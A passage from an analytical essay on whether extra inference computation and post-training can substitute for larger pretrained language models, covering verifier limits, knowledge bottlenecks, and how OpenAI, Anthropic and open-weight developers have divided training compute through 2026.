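Five attempts by the cheap model fixed more bugs for less than a third of the price. The cheap model may not be the smallest of the three, since prices also reflect profit margins and efficient design. The comparison again assumes that tests can identify the attempt that worked.

Waiting time depends on the method. Separate attempts can run in parallel, so 100 of them needn't take much longer than one if enough hardware is free. Because they share a prompt, the hardware can also process them more efficiently than 100 unrelated requests. Revisions must be generated one after another, as must the tokens of a long chain of thought. Small models have an advantage here because they usually write faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the general point that faster generation allows more reasoning in the same time.

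Very long reasoning weakens the small model's price advantage, however. Brown and colleagues restore the context term that the $2N$ formula leaves out, so that each token costs

$$2\,(N + 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times \text{context}),$$

where context is the number of tokens so far. For a network shaped like Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the second term reaches 26 billion at 100,000 tokens, more than three times the parameter count. The same term grows by less relative to size in the 70B model. A token from the larger model then costs about six times as much as one from the smaller, instead of nearly nine.

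Memory access, the time a chip spends fetching stored data, is also a bottleneck. *Kinetics* (2025) criticizes Snell, Brown and others for largely overlooking it. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens, and longer answers and more attempts both add to those results. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) likewise objects that researchers have optimized these methods for computation and not for the performance of the whole system. A small model that beats a larger one at equal computation could therefore lose to it on real hardware.

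Ord argues more broadly that the expense will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his argument as two claims: more reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers, and its returns are otherwise poor, because it takes about 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If so, developers would pay for most of the benefit again with every query. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is too little data on reinforcement learning to support the second claim. Falling prices will make today's abilities affordable before long, but small and large models both get cheaper, so this doesn't settle the choice between them.

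Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how people measure the cost of inference scaling. Suppose an AI system spends \$1 on a job that would cost \$10 to have a person do, and \$10 on a job that would cost \$100. It used ten times as much computation on the second job only because that job was ten times as big. Redwood Research counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. In a February 2026 comment on a forum copy of the post, Ord replied that this early, efficient range looks even better than Redwood Research had suggested, and that the poor returns come later, at high spending. By Redwood Research's standard, 404 attempts at one problem are inference scaling, and each extra attempt moves the price of a small model that depends on them further from a large model's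 price.

### Checkers, knowledge and open-ended work

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that results depend heavily on the verifier. Hariri and colleagues warn that an incomplete verifier lets through more wrong answers as attempts increase, and that choosing the answer with the highest learned score can lead to over-optimization. They recommend evaluating the whole system, including the prompt, the verifier and the stopping rule, instead of crediting the result to the model alone.

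When a system can check its answers well, the variety of ideas it generates can become the bottleneck. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) studies visual puzzles that come with solved examples, so a system can test a proposed rule on the examples before using it. Exploring a wider variety of ideas at the start was more productive than drawing extra samples later, when the system turns ideas into exact rules, because those extra samples brought diminishing returns. A small model that keeps producing the same idea would gain little from more attempts, even with a perfect checker.

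Missing knowledge is a more basic obstacle. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of the models, more thinking didn't consistently make answers more accurate or reduce invented facts. Sometimes it made the models answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and sometimes the models invented details to support their first guess.

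The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If $A$ is the true answer to a question $Q$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $Y$ is whatever the model writes, then

$$I(A; Y \mid Q) \le I(A; \theta \mid Q),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computation can rearrange the information in the parameters but can't add to it. This limit doesn't matter much in mathematics, where the question itself determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. It matters a great deal for the birthplace of a minor official, which no amount of reasoning can produce if the model never learned it.

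OpenAI's results for o1 fit this distinction reasonably well. On difficult science questions, o1 outscored GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and 25 in chemistry, but by only 8 in biology, where answers probably depend more on remembered facts.

One result from Roberts and colleagues seems to contradict this. On simple knowledge questions, an overtrained 84M model scored 14.6% and a 901M model 5.8%. But the 84M model was trained on far more text and could make about 12 attempts. A user who doesn't know the answer to a factual question can't tell which of 12 guesses is right. A small model can avoid this problem by searching documents, but then the missing information comes from the documents, not from extra computation.

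The gains are least clear in open-ended work such as writing and advice. OpenAI asked people to compare o1-preview with GPT-4o on difficult open-ended prompts, and they preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Sequoia Capital interviewed three OpenAI researchers who advocate letting models think longer, and even the introduction to that interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, says that o1 is better at mathematics than at essays.

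*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that on open-ended tasks, a better base model may help more than extra computation at answer time, because there may be no easy way to check an answer and no clear goal to search for. A language model can judge the answers, but Hariri and colleagues note that such judges are biased towards longer answers and towards answers in certain positions. If a small model writes 100 essays and such a judge picks one, it may pick a long essay rather than the best one.

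A larger model may also benefit more from the same extra computation. It can produce more varied good candidates and better intermediate steps, and it may be better at detecting its own errors. If so, giving both models more computation would sometimes widen the gap. A small model has the best chance of replacing a larger one when it already answers the questions correctly some of the time, its answers can be checked reliably, and it doesn't have too many users.

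## How developers have divided compute since ChatGPT

The companies with the most experience in both post-training and training larger models run many private experiments before committing to a big training run, so their spending is a clue to what those experiments found. If post-training could replace a larger model, these companies should have stopped paying for larger ones.

How developers divide compute is only indirect evidence of whether post-training can replace larger models. A company deciding how to spend its next dollar compares a little more pretraining with a little more post-training. If it picks post-training, that was probably the better use of the dollar given the pretraining it had already paid for, but this doesn't show that post-training could have replaced that pretraining. Competition, chip shortages and the cost of serving users also affect the choice.

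Developers also keep most of the numbers secret. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a database of 1,102 notable AI models, and Our World in Data notes that about half have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, but OpenAI doesn't publish how they are related. A release often combines a new base model, new data and new tuning, and outsiders can seldom tell which of these raised the scores.

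### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but had finished training it the previous August, so it wasn't a response to ChatGPT's success. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that training used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training would then have started in spring 2022, a few months after OpenAI announced that people preferred a tuned 1.3B model to GPT-3.

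An A100 can do at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At a third of that speed, GPT-4's training run would have taken about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3's. This estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which places GPT-4 above $10^{25}$.

OpenAI therefore knew how well tuning worked and still paid for a much larger pretraining run. GPT-4's exam scores were almost the same before and after RLHF, which suggests that the larger run improved abilities that tuning would not have. Dario Amodei worked on both GPT-3 and RLHF at OpenAI before becoming Anthropic's chief executive. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow quotes him as saying that the whole reason for scaling up was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". On this account, developers scaled up partly to have models capable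 enough for RLHF.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

tmychow recounts that OpenAI's new models were smaller for about two years after GPT-4. In February 2025, the company released GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on more pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes it as a research preview with broader knowledge, more natural conversation and fewer invented facts. OpenAI soon withdrew it from the API.

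Data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help explain why. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to set shared limits on AI development. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own losses and some objections. (Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws.)

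One objection was that developers measure loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples. The scores come from Anthropic's capability index, which puts models on a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
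| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so they very probably share a base or have nearly identical ones. Comparing them is about as close as OpenAI's public record comes to holding the base fixed. Reasoning training, together with the longer answers it makes useful, added 15.5 points to the index, while GPT-4.5's extra pretraining added 10 points over GPT-4o. Reasoning training probably also cost far less.

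Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Part of the last increase must come from extended thinking, which 3.7 introduced.

These figures support a version of the task claim. A model with GPT-4o's base and o1's training outscored GPT-4.5, which had a better base but no reasoning training. To test the same-tuning claim, we would need a fourth score, for GPT-4.5's base with o1's training, but OpenAI never released such a model. If the gains from the better base and the reasoning training added up, it would have scored about 152, above o3. The score would have been higher if each improvement made the other more effective, and lower if each made the other less effective. OpenAI's early withdrawal of GPT-4.5 shows that the company had found a cheaper way to improve its models, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4.5 would have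 improved with o1's training.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each new number.

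Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, most language models were trained with about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The new methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, so expanding post-training was clearly the better investment. For a developer spending \$200 million on pretraining and \$2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another \$400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another \$4 million.

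Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, in line with the compute-equivalent gains for reasoning models. In its illustration, a model with \$20 million of pretraining and \$2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with \$200 million of pretraining and \$2 million of the older kind. Post-training substitutes for pretraining here, but only in comparison with a model that uses the older post-training.

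According to Epoch AI, giving GPT-4.5 the new training as well would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had. Running a larger model through practice problems is slow, and Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

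Chips were another limit. Transformer reports an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of $10^{27}$ operations would probably have used about half of them for three months, and a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 800,000. OpenAI also needed its chips to answer users and run experiments. Such a shortage would have discouraged giant runs even if OpenAI had thought them worthwhile.

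### Reinforcement learning's share

Post-training's compute advantage over pretraining shrinks as developers do more of it. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute reaches 10% after four months and equals pretraining after eight. Tripling it then takes as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this growth couldn't last much more than another year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

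This is a forecast from a trend, not a measured split. OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually publish how much of a training run's compute went to reinforcement learning. It is also unclear which compute to count, because a developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training should then count towards the small one's total.

### GPT-6

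The forecast proved right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates, in data published by Our World in Data, that training took about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the most for any model in Epoch's database. That is about 45 times the GPT-4 figure worked out above and 3,000 times GPT-3's.

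A training run can set a compute record without its pretraining setting one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no breakdown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that "so much" of Astra's compute goes into safety and alignment, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Some of that compute is presumably post-training.

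The losses are better evidence that OpenAI went back to improving its base models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, which began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

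Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, and that pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. This is probably right in outline, but it understates the role of pretraining in the earlier period. If OpenAI's models got smaller while their losses stayed level, then pretraining was improving and OpenAI was using the improvement to make models cheaper.

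The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction, GPT-4o could look no better than GPT-4 even if it is. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in 2026 is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

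Lower loss also doesn't have to come from a larger network. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better training. He expects the large companies to keep investing in pretraining because it gives a model its knowledge, while post-training lets the model access it.

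Astra, the product of the larger training run, scores 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found the two level on its general index, although Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token. In programming, Astra scored two points higher with a third of the tokens, for about the same cost per task. Astra's higher price is only a rough sign that it is the larger network. If it is, OpenAI has partly reversed the shift toward small models that reason at length, since the more expensive model now needs fewer tokens for programming tasks.

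Astra's biggest gains may not show up in those averages. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of computer use, where Sol scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long.

### Anthropic's smaller runs

Anthropic seems to have used much less compute on each model. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. That is less than a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Astra. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic cofounder, said some of them used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said the figure includes reinforcement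 learning.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Claude Fable and the related Mythos models could have used more compute. So although Claude Fable 5.1 is only two points behind Astra on Epoch AI's index, it doesn't follow that Anthropic nearly matched Astra with a ninth of the compute.

"Algorithmic progress" is also much broader than post-training. It covers anything that gets more ability from the same compute, such as a better mix of data, a more efficient network or a better training schedule. Chinchilla beat Gopher through this kind of progress, without any tuning. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to ability, but weak evidence that tuning made up the difference.

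Anthropic's record suggests that both mattered. The three Sonnets improved with almost no change in loss. By contrast, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased model from November 2026 that had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model on the chart.

According to oaoage, Kaplan objected that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This objection makes sense only if he thinks reinforcement learning can substitute for some pretraining.

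Anthropic still considers compute important despite its smaller runs. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes experiments. OpenAI's final run also shrank in 2025, while its total spending on research compute grew. Epoch AI puts that spending at about \$5 billion in 2024 and a projected \$9 billion in 2025, so even a \$200 million training run would be a small share of the total.

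Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because many techniques help more in larger runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A developer that credits the whole gain to the algorithm overlooks that the gain also required a large run.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish parameter counts, and these counts have grown as they built larger models. If post-training had made size unnecessary, these developers could have kept tuning one modest network.

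| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, 70B (July 2023) | Llama 3.1, 405B (July 2024) |
| DeepSeek | V2, 236B (May 2024) | R1, 671B (January 2025) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5, 72B (September 2024) | Qwen3-Coder, 480B (July 2025) |

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, six months after R1 had shown what reinforcement learning could do.

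A larger model doesn't always need more computation per token. Qwen2.5-72B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Coder, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 35 billion of its 480 billion. Alibaba therefore made the network almost seven times larger while cutting the computation per token by about half. Moonshot made a similar choice with Kimi K2. Both companies added parameters while avoiding much of the running cost that usually makes large models less attractive than small ones.

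They also kept improving models without enlarging them. These scores and their 90% ranges come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | First version | Later reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 139.3 (133.6–141.5) | 145.3 (142.0–147.8) |
| Kimi K2 | 140.4 (136.4–142.4) | 145.1 (142.5–146.9) |

Each model gained five or six points within four months at the same size. The base model may still have changed, and longer answers account for part of the gain. Still, Qwen3-235B's reasoning version scored at least as well as Qwen3-Coder (142.9), which has twice as many parameters but was tuned differently.

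The Llama 3.1 family comes closer to comparing models with the same tuning, because Meta released all three sizes together. On the same index, the 8B model scores 115.5, the 70B model 125.1 and the 405B model 127.7. Going from 8B to 70B clearly helped, but the nearly sixfold increase from 70B to 405B added less than three points, well within the margin of error. Five months later, Llama 3.3 scored 126.9 with 70B parameters, which made the 405B model hard to justify for most uses.

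Google's Gemma 3, with 27B parameters, overtook it in March 2025 with 130.7 points, though here too the ranges overlap. A small model can evidently catch up with a large one eight months older when both have been extensively tuned. Newer pretraining may have contributed as much as newer tuning.

Epoch AI notes that Meta's next large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, took more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing companies. Several of those companies had put their effort into reasoning training instead of larger runs.
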